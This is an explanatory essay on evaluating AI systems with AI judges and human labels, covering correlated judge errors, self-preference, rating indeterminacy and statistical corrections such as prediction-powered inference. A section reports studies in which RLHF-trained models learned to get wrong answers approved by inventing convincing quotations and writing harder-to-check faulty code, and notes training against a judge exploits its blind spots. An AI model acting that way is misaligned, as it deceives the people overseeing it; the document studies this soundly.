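The formula that gave the effective size of a panel of AI judges comes from the statistics of averages. Suppose n judges score an answer, each judge's error has variance V, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average score then has this variance:

V × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent judges has an error variance of V/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

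m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2. One AI judge and one person whose errors correlate at 0.1 are equivalent to 2 / 1.1, which is also about 1.8. The formula assumes all the judges are equally accurate, so it overstates the value of a person who makes many more mistakes than the AI judge.

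### Shared errors among models

Choosing judges from different companies does little to make their errors independent. In the nine-judge panel that Kohli tested, the errors of two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, and the average for models from different companies was 0.39. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Seven judges with a correlation of 0.39 would be equivalent to 2.1 independent judges, but when Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven companies, the panel was equivalent to 1.9. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason in writing made their errors more alike.

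All nine judges disagreed with the majority of 100 people on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent judges would be expected to do so on fewer than one. Some of the items were ambiguous, but ambiguity does not explain most of the overlap. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

More capable models also seem to make more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Its measure of similarity works like Cohen's kappa, but calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracy. Suppose two models each get half of a set of four-option questions right. If their answers are independent, both are right on 25% of the questions and both choose the same wrong option on another 8%, so they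 agree on a third. If they agree on 60% instead, their similarity is 0.4. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, instead of only its final choice.

Goel and colleagues compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and they did not establish its cause. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study does not show how similar today's leading models are.

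In a second experiment, nine models judged written answers from 39 models without any reference answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Accurate models resemble one another, so the researchers controlled for accuracy, and the correlation between score and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%.

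Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after recruiters' tendency to prefer candidates like themselves, but it can occur without favouritism. If the judge and the answering model have the same wrong date for a treaty, the judge will mark that date correct. A judge from another company helps only to the extent that its knowledge differs from the answering model's.

Different mistakes are useful in training too. In the weak-to-strong experiment, a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker model, its teacher. Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, and the strong model gained more when its mistakes differed more from its teacher's. It also correctly answered 42% of the test questions that the teacher got right but a strong model trained on correct labels got wrong, so it was learning something from the teacher that it didn't otherwise use.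 A person who is less accurate than a model overall might teach it something in the same way.

People's errors may be more independent than models' errors, but this is harder to establish. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. By the formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 between people and 0.33 to 0.39 between models. The comparison favours people because the study counts their majority verdict as correct, even if most of them misread a sentence. Kohli also drew the ten labels at random from the totals for each item, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

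A developer who already has an AI judge mainly needs to know how strongly the judge's errors correlate with a person's. Kohli's data can't show this, for the same reason. An experiment could measure it by having people and AI judges mark the same answers to questions that can be checked mechanically, such as programming problems with hidden tests.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers more highly than they deserve. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve their higher ratings. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate bias from real differences in quality in 20 models.

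The 20 models answered 100 mostly everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good one. It saw each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model made it both times. For the baseline, the model compared two equally good answers by other models, one of which the researchers had designated in advance as the target.

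self-preference = share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer − share of baseline pairs in which it chose the target

| Model | Chose its own answer | Chose the target | Self-preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74% | 43% | +31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 34% | +23 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 40% | 37% | +2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | −23 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. A model's bias wasn't clearly related to the quality of its answers, so a developer can't assume that the strongest model is the fairest judge.

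These results depend on GPT-5 and Gemini being right about which answers are equally good. Their scores correlated at 0.66. On 1,000 answers chosen to be hard to separate, three human experts' groupings matched the scores for 80% of pairs. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate Claude's answers, Claude would seem biased against itself when it correctly preferred another model's. Four of the 20 models also did little better than chance at picking the better of two clearly unequal answers, so their bias figures mean little. The paper's breakdown by question type is also hard to trust, because it gives one Qwen model a bias of 34 to 54 points on types that make up 86% of the questions, although the model's overall figure is 12 points.

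The medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a more uniform bias. Models ranked a set of answers that included their own, and every judge favoured its own answer, placing it on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Even models whose answers were among the weakest did this, and knowing which model had written an answer did not explain the bias.

The two studies tested mostly different models and measured bias differently, which may explain the contrast. The subject may matter too. A model's medical answer reflects its assumptions about the treatment, and it will usually apply the same assumptions when it judges that answer. Answers about showerheads depend less on such assumptions. If this is right, self-preference in specialised work is partly an extreme case of shared error, and hiding the authors' names would not remove it.

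The bias can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, found that models built on Qwen mostly favoured one another. A judge may also favour models that learned from its own output, an effect called preference leakage in work that Yang and colleagues cite. Suppose a developer uses a large model to write training examples for a small one, then to compare the small one with a competitor. The small model has an unfair advantage because it has picked up the judge's style and some of its mistakes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a preference for a model's own answers from a preference for its family's.

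Developers can reduce self-preference without involving people. Yang and colleagues had four biased judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. A judge unrelated to the candidates should also help, although Goel and colleagues found that even a separate judge favours models that make the same mistakes it does.

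### How reliable people are

Human judges have weaknesses too, and training can teach a model to exploit them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier findings that people often overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The researchers then tested whether ordinary training makes a model better at getting wrong answers approved.

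In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five hired readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, using the story, the question and the argument. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more when they were right.

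Wen and colleagues compared each model before and after reinforcement learning. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

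| Task and reward | Rise in answers people approved (points) | Wrong answers approved: before training | Wrong answers approved: after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the models' answers were correct. For the stories, the trained models invented more convincing quotations and kept their arguments consistent. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become lazier.

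Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of this result may come from mistakes in the training. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. During training, the language model saw such a short extract that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it, so it had little chance to learn to answer correctly and learned to be persuasive instead.

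They reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased while accuracy fell. They didn't repeat the test with human readers or rerun the other two versions. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on users' ratings has already had this effect in real products.

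The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It weakens the finding about the human readers much less, because they, unlike the model, had the full story. When a model had learned to argue plausibly for answers it couldn't know, careful readers given three minutes approved about two thirds of its wrong answers, an error rate that would make an AI judge look unfit for the job.

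However, the correct answers in the story task also came from people, three to five of whom had answered each question without a time limit. So the experiment shows only that three minutes is too short for people to judge these answers, not that they can't judge them. The Polish examiners described earlier likewise thought the AI-written judgments looked sound until they read them closely.

Later work supports the same conclusion about training but offers less evidence about human readers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback raised the share of a model's answers rated perfect to more than 80%. In a test with a marketplace setting, the model also made more unverified claims and more often used vague wording or misled with literally true statements.

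Careful judgement takes a long time. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked 20 graduate-level researchers to compare pairs of answers. A comparison took 7.3 minutes on average when the answers came from models of very different ability, and 10.4 minutes when they came from the same model. At 7.3 minutes each, the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons that crowdworkers made for Constitutional AI would have taken about 16,000 hours. A developer who needs that many labels has a strong reason to hurry people, and tired or hurried people are more likely to miss something when answers are long.

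Even with more time, people can be inconsistent. In the study by Feng and colleagues, human evaluators gave conflicting verdicts on 33% of answer pairs for complex tasks when the order of the answers changed. The best models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. By this measure, people were no more consistent than the best AI judges of 2025. This doesn't show which were more accurate, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

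Labellers may also ask a chatbot for the answer, and their labels are then no longer an independent check on the AI judge. Suppose people who work alone agree with the judge 70% of the time, but 30% of labellers copy a chatbot that agrees with it 95% of the time. The measured agreement will be 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 95% = 77.5%, which overstates how well the judge matches people. Any mistake the judge shares with the chatbot will also appear in the data as a human judgement.

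### Cases with more than one right rating

People can disagree about a rating without either being wrong. One reader may find a sarcastic comment toxic, another may not, and a third may think both ratings are reasonable. Researchers often make each person choose one rating, then treat the majority choice as correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that this can lead a developer to choose the wrong AI judge.

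Suppose a person rates 100 comments. She finds 20 clearly toxic and 50 clearly harmless, and thinks either rating is reasonable for the other 30. When she has to choose, she labels those 30 harmless. Judge A sorts the comments into the same three groups but labels the 30 unclear ones toxic when it has to choose. Judge B rates all 30 as clearly harmless.

| | Agreement with her forced choices | Comments flagged as toxic |
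|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70% | 50 |
| Judge B | 100% | 20 |

If the filter should block any comment that a reader could reasonably call toxic, Judge A is right every time and Judge B lets 30 such comments through. A developer who looks only at agreement will still choose Judge B.

The remedy is to let people select every rating they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call these ratings a response set, and prove that it cannot be recovered from forced choices unless the form has a separate option for each possible set, such as "maybe" for a comment that could go either way. In the final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they tested nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. Judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

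The earlier version shows how much results can depend on information the labels leave out. It used a public set of online comments whose published ratings don't distinguish "not toxic" from "hard to say". Guerdan and colleagues therefore had to assume how many of the people who gave one of those ratings would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the raters on whether to allow or block a comment 61% of the time, and Mistral Small 6% of the time. If 40% would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed 42% of the time and Mistral Small 100%. Mistral Small's figures are what would result if it called nearly every comment toxic. More labels of the same kind would not show which assumption is right.

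The developer also has to choose a cutoff, such as blocking a comment if at least half of the raters would accept "toxic" as a rating. Guerdan and colleagues call the cutoff a policy decision. The correct cutoff depends on what the filter is for, so neither a better judge nor a more careful rater can find it.

### The argument from authority

Questions like this are the basis for a different argument for human feedback, which doesn't depend on people being more accurate than models:

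1. Some labels concern what a system should aim at, such as how blunt it should be with someone who is grieving.
2. A label of this kind is right only if it matches what the people entitled to decide want.
3. A more capable model therefore can't overrule those people by knowing more.
4. So those people have to supply the labels.

Someone who believes in moral truths that don't depend on what people want can reject step 2. On that view, people could be wrong about what a system should aim at, and a wise enough model could correct them. But this wouldn't settle who may impose the model's answer on people who disagree with it.

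Even if step 2 is right, it covers fewer labels than it may seem to. The readers in the story experiment were entitled to want correct answers, but they still approved wrong ones. Similarly, people may have authority over the rule that a filter should block threats and still misjudge whether a particular message in an unfamiliar dialect is a threat. So for most labels, human judgement is a measurement that can be wrong.

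**Whose views count.** Step 2 doesn't say which people are entitled to decide. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow the preferences of its own researchers and hired labellers, who were not elected. Guerdan and colleagues point out that the raters could be all the users in a region, one demographic group or a set of licensed experts.

How a developer weights different groups of raters can change the result even when every rater is careful. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another would call a joke toxic, and the filter blocks anything that at least half of the raters, after weighting, call toxic. If the developer weights the groups equally, the share is 45% and the filter allows the joke. If the first group gets 70% of the weight, the share is 51% and the filter blocks it. A model can apply either weighting but can't determine which is correct. Hiring more raters doesn't settle the question,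 because the developer decides whom to hire. So human labels carry authority only if the raters, or the people who chose them, had a right to decide.

Step 4 doesn't follow from the earlier steps, because a model might predict what people want well enough that nobody has to ask them. A model that had learned from many people's ratings could plausibly even reflect the views of a population better than a single rater does. In a simulation by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on a single rater differed from decisions based on the whole population of raters on 30% of items.

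Evidence on such predictions is mixed. On the medical cases from the MOOVE platform, a small open model matched clinicians' preferences about as well as another clinician did. But models seem worse at predicting how divided people are, which a developer needs to know in order to respect a large minority. In Kohli's study, how much the nine judges disagreed about an item had a correlation of only 0.30 with how much the 100 people disagreed. Kohli's items were about whether one sentence follows from another, so models might do better or worse at predicting disagreement about values.

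Predicting a decision accurately is also different from making it. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. The difference hardly matters for the wording of one chatbot reply, and people can reasonably let a model apply their general instructions to thousands of cases, as Constitutional AI did with its sixteen principles. It matters more for the instructions themselves, because people can change their minds about what they want. A model that perfectly predicted the crowdworkers' older harmlessness labels would have kept rewarding evasive replies after Bai and colleagues decided they wanted an assistant that explains its refusals.

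## How many human labels are needed to correct an AI judge

To find out how often a model is right, a developer can have people check a random sample of its answers or have an AI judge check all of them. The human sample is small, and the AI verdicts may be consistently too generous or too harsh. Statistical methods can combine the two. But if the judge is no better at judging than the model is at answering, adding AI verdicts, however many there are, helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels. The calculations below treat the human labels as correct, so where people make mistakes, the methods measure how often the model agrees with people rather than how often it is right.

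### Judge bias

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. Its judge accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 810 | 20 |
| Judge rejects | 90 | 80 |

The judge agrees with the truth on 890 answers, or 89%. But it accepts only 830, so it puts the model's accuracy at 83%. Judge bias is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are right. Write b for the model's accuracy, p for the share of right answers the judge accepts and q for the share of wrong answers it rejects:

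bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

The judge wrongly accepts 2% of all answers and wrongly rejects 9%, so its bias is −7 percentage points. More AI verdicts would make its 83% estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce this bias.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a few human labels to measure the bias and remove it. Count an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. The estimate of the model's accuracy is then

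average AI verdict on the unlabelled answers + average of (human label − AI verdict) on the labelled answers

The estimate of the share of answers people would accept is the sum of two terms. The first is the judge's acceptance rate on a very large unlabelled set, which is precise but biased. The second corrects for that bias, using answers that both a person and the judge have checked. Suppose the judge accepts 83.0% of the unlabelled set. On 1,000 labelled answers, people accept 905 and the judge accepts 836, a difference of 6.9 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 83.0 + 6.9 = 89.9%.

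This estimate is unbiased, however inaccurate the judge is, if the labelled answers are a random sample from the same pool as the rest. The judge's average verdict is then the same in both sets, apart from chance. The formula adds one average and subtracts the other, so they cancel out and leave the average human label.

A bad judge does make the estimate less precise. With N unlabelled and n labelled answers, the variance is

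V(AI verdict) / N + V(human label − AI verdict) / n

AI verdicts are cheap, so the developer can make the first term as small as they like by collecting more of them. The second term shrinks only with more human labels. In the example, the difference between the human label and the AI verdict has a variance of 0.105, while the human label alone has a variance of 0.09. Using the judge in this way is therefore worse than ignoring it. With the judge, 1,000 human labels give an estimate only as precise as about 856 would give without it.

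A later version, called PPI++, solves this problem by giving the AI verdicts a weight, λ:

average human label + λ × (average AI verdict on the unlabelled answers − average AI verdict on the labelled answers)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best weight in the example is about 0.45. The judge accepted 83.6% of the labelled answers but only 83.0% of the rest, which suggests that the labelled sample had slightly too many right answers, so the estimate falls from 90.5% to 90.2%. The AI verdicts only help to show whether chance made the human-labelled sample look better or worse than the whole.

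### The limit of a factor of two

How much this helps depends on the correlation, ρ, between the human labels and the AI verdicts. With the best weight and unlimited AI verdicts, n human labels are worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

human labels on their own. The squared correlation is the share of the uncertainty about an answer that the judge's verdict removes. Before the verdict, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. An accepted answer is right 810 times out of 830, which leaves a variance of about 0.024. A rejected answer is right 90 times out of 170, which leaves 0.249. The weighted average of the two is 0.062, or 31% less than 0.09. So ρ² is about 0.31, and 1,000 human labels are worth at most about 1,455. Most of this gain comes early. With 10,000 AI verdicts the figure is already about 1,397.

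Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no other unbiased method can do better with the same data. They also proved that if a judge's agreement with the truth is at least one half and no higher than the model's accuracy, the squared correlation is at most one half. Such a judge can at most double the effective number of human labels.

The reasoning behind the limit takes four steps:

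1. A judge that accepted every answer would agree with the truth exactly as often as the model is right. Rejecting answers improves on this only if most of the rejected answers are wrong. So if the judge's agreement is no higher than the model's accuracy, at least half of the answers it rejects are right. In the example, 90 of the 170 are.
2. Since the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, at least half of the answers it accepts are right too. Whatever the verdict, then, the answer has a chance x of being right that is at least one half. The remaining variance, x(1 − x), is therefore at least half the chance of its being wrong.
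3. Averaged over all answers, the chance of being wrong is 1 − b, so the average remaining variance is at least (1 − b)/2.
4. The variance before the verdict was b(1 − b). The share that remains is therefore at least 1/(2b), which is never less than one half.

The last step gives a slightly stricter limit of 2b, or 1.8 for a model that is right 90% of the time. The table applies this limit to the number of human labels needed to measure such a model's accuracy with 95% confidence, assuming unlimited AI verdicts.

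| Margin of error | Human labels alone | With the judge in the example | With the best judge under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 points | 384 | 264 | 213 |
| ±2 points | 864 | 594 | 480 |
| ±1 point | 3,457 | 2,377 | 1,921 |

For a margin of two points, the example judge saves 270 labels. If each label takes an expert an hour, as the comparisons in GDPval did, the saving is worthwhile, but the developer still needs nearly 600 hours of expert time.

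### How a weaker judge can reverse a ranking

Developers often care less about a model's exact accuracy than about which of two models is better. A constant bias would not affect the order, but a judge's bias can depend on the model. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades other models' answers by whether they match its own. It grades two stronger models, which both get those 80 questions right and some of the other 20. On those 20, the judge marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct, so the more accurate model gets the lower score.

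| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model and judge both right | 80 | 80 |
| Model right, judge wrong | 5 | 15 |
| Model and judge both wrong | 15 | 5 |
| True accuracy | 85% | 95% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 95% | 85% |

Model B loses ten points because it correctly answers ten more of the questions that the judge gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that on yes-or-no questions, the better model always gets the lower score when every model is right wherever the judge is. Human labels can correct this, but the judge adds very little to them. In such cases, 1,000 human labels combined with the judge are worth at most 1,125 human labels alone, and for Model B the formula gives only about 1,009.

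Real models don't improve so neatly, and on questions with more than two options, two models can give different wrong answers. But the problem also occurs in practice. Dorner and colleagues scored ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key. Llama was right on 79% of the questions, but the resulting ranking was badly out of order.

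A judge with a high agreement rate can still rank models in the wrong order, because its errors can all favour the same model. A judge that agrees with the truth 95% of the time can rate one model five points too high and another five points too low, so it could misrank two models nearly ten points apart. Leading models often differ by only a few points. Dorner and colleagues calculate that agreement alone would guarantee the right order only if it were above 99% for every model.

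High agreement can also come from chance, as in the example for Cohen's kappa. If a model is right 99% of the time, a judge that accepts 99% of its answers at random has no bias and judges about 98% of them correctly, but it adds no information to the human labels.

But low agreement can be harmless if the errors are random. In another MMLU test, Dorner and colleagues used a simulated judge that gave the right answer 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. It preserved the ranking almost perfectly.

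### The tests on MMLU and MT-Bench

Dorner and colleagues measured the correlation between the true scores and the judges' scores, then used it to calculate the largest factor by which each judge could reduce the number of human labels needed. On MMLU, this factor was below two, and often much lower, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged a weaker model, Llama 3 70B.

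Experts had compared answers from six chatbots on MT-Bench, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The factor came close to two for some chatbots but stayed below two for all of them.

A judge that gives probabilities is more useful than one that only accepts or rejects. When Dorner and colleagues used the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer on MMLU, the factor by which the judge reduced the number of human labels needed rose for every model. It went slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which is 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

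All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges have higher agreement rates, but the models they test have improved too, and the limit depends only on how a judge compares with the model it tests.

### Ways round the limit

The surest way to reduce human labelling is to use a judge that makes far fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model, it can multiply the value of the human labels by at most 2/ε. A judge with half the model's error rate could therefore make the human labels up to four times as valuable. To cut human labelling by 90%, a developer testing a model that is right 90% of the time would need a judge that is right at least 98% of the time.

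Such a judge is plausible where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or where a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. It is also plausible for the many products that run on small, cheap models, because a leading model can judge their answers with far fewer errors than they make. The limit is most restrictive for the newest and strongest models, because no better model is available to judge them.

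Stratified sampling can also help. The developer sorts the questions into groups, such as school subjects, and estimates the accuracy in each group separately. A judge that is weaker than the model overall may still be stronger in some subjects, and the limit doesn't apply there. Stratifying rarely made much difference, however. The factor stayed below two in all 57 MMLU subjects when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, and it exceeded two in only six subjects when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4.

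The proof also assumes that people label a random sample, which the January 2026 revision states more explicitly than the 2025 version. A developer may do better by choosing which answers people label. The proof covers only unbiased methods, so a method that accepts a small bias in return for more precision can sometimes beat the proven limit.

The limit concerns measuring a model's average accuracy. It doesn't apply to training, where a judge's random errors can cancel out.

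The limit also applies to people. Dorner and colleagues point out that if crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they are grading, their labels add little to those of experts.

### Correcting for the judge's error rates

An older method estimates the judge's two error rates and works backwards from them. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For an AI judge, the formula is

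accuracy = (share accepted + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.83 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.63 / 0.7 = 90%. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. When J is small, small errors in the estimated rates become large errors in the result. If J is 0.2, an error of one percentage point in the share accepted changes the result by five percentage points.

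If the developer uses the 1,000 human labels only to estimate p and q, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 455 human labels alone. With PPI++, the same labels gave an estimate as precise as one from 1,455 labels, or 1,000 more. The older method is less precise because it ignores that people accepted about 90% of the labelled answers. Its advantage is that the labelled answers don't have to come from the model under test, so a developer could measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model, as long as the rates stay the same.

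*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition under which this correction works better than using the same labels to evaluate the model directly. With unlimited AI verdicts and plenty of labels, the condition amounts to a squared correlation above one half between the AI verdicts and the human labels. Dorner and colleagues' theorem implies that a judge can never meet it if it agrees with the human labels no more often than the model is right. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where the model is right half the time. If such a judge is right 90% of the time, it meets the condition only for models with an accuracy between about 17% and 83%.

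Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. None of the judges met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the original prediction-powered estimate is more precise than the older correction unless the judge is perfect. The paper also compares the methods on three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes per pair and a tenth of the votes used as human labels. The older correction gave almost useless 90% confidence intervals, 76 to 96 points wide, while those from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide.

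By the ordinary formula, however, 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so the AI verdicts seem to have added little or nothing. The judges were weak on this task, with estimated J between 0.14 and 0.46. GPT-5.2 was no better than the much older GPT-4o-mini on one pair of models and worse on another. Using the uncorrected verdicts was still unsafe, because in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the 90% intervals based on them never contained the true win rate.

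Sometimes a developer only needs to show that a model's failure rate is below a threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that converts this threshold into the share of answers the judge would reject if the model failed at exactly that rate. Suppose the developer wants to show that the model in the example fails less than 12% of the time. The judge rejects 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, so at a failure rate of 12% it would reject 0.12 × 80% + 0.88 × 10% = 18.4% of all answers. It actually rejects 17%, which is below the converted threshold.

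If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the model would pass. But when the rates are estimated from 1,000 human labels, allowing for error in the estimates lowers the limit to about 16.8%, so the model fails. A standard test using only the 1,000 human labels would pass it, since 10% is below that test's limit of about 10.3%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from estimating the error rates the "oracle gap". In their experiments on toxic comments and unsafe answers, their test beat human labels alone when the judge was good. Prediction-powered methods usually did better still, but no method matched a judge with known error rates.

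One way to narrow this gap is to restrict the error rates to plausible values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the latter within ranges calculated from the human labels. This can introduce a small bias but makes the estimate less variable. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that did not divide the data into groups. A version that groups cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, which is roughly what 43% more human labels would achieve. The gains were largest when there were the fewest human labels.

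### When the error rates shift

The methods fail under different kinds of distribution shift. Prediction-powered inference needs the human-labelled answers to have the same mix of right and wrong as the test. Suppose the labels come from harder questions, on which the model is right half the time. The judge accepts 55% of those answers, a bias of +5 points. On the test, it accepts 83% when 90% are right, a bias of −7 points. The original formula subtracts the +5 and gives 83 − 5 = 78%. The older correction still gives 90%, because p and q have not changed. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason.

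The older correction fails when p or q differs between models. Suppose a second model is right 85% of the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing and the judge rejects only half of them. The judge accepts 84% of its answers. Correcting this figure with the rates measured on the first model gives (0.84 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 91%, which ranks the worse model above the better one.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this. Two judges graded the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. According to the answer key, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The table gives each method's estimate of Gemma's lead in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

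| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Error-rate correction, shared rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Error-rate correction, separate rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Sharing the error rates made the comparison much worse than no correction, and the intervals did not reveal the problem. Both judges were poor at spotting Gemma's wrong answers. For Mistral Large, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Measuring the rates separately removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the right winner but overestimated its lead.

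Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with its margin of error. A clear difference is a reason not to share error rates between models, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that sharing them is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J was small enough to be chance. The shared correction still put Qwen ahead by 5.7 or 8.9 points, depending on the judge, with intervals that excluded a tie.

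Checking whether the error rates are stable requires human labels for each model, which offsets much of the labelling saved by sharing rates. Fiedler suggests that developers can use shared rates in later tests once they have shown that a judge's error rates are stable across a particular set of models.

Assuming that the judge's error rates stay constant is risky when a model has trained against the judge, because training favours the wrong answers that the judge accepts. Suppose that during a training run, the model's accuracy stays at 90% and the judge continues to accept 90% of correct answers, but the share of wrong answers it rejects falls from 80% to 20%. The judge now accepts 89% of all answers, and correcting that figure with the error rates from the start of the run gives an estimated accuracy of 98.6%.

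## How to divide the work between people and AI

A developer can have experts review a random sample, write criteria, look at the cases that are hard for an AI judge, or check everything a new product does for its first users. Each arrangement reveals some errors and misses others.

| Arrangement | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write references and rubrics, and an AI judge applies them | Mistakes the experts foresaw | Faults that no criterion mentions, and criteria the judge misapplies |
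| A router sends selected items to people | Mistakes on kinds of item where human labels have helped before | Mistakes on the kinds of item it leaves to the AI |
| The AI judge escalates items when it is unsure or when judges disagree | Borderline cases | Errors on which the judges are confident and agree |
| People audit a random sample | How common errors are, including errors nobody expected | Most individual errors, and nearly all rare ones |
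| People review everything at first and less as results come in | Frequent errors, before they reach many users | Rare errors, and errors that begin after most review has stopped |

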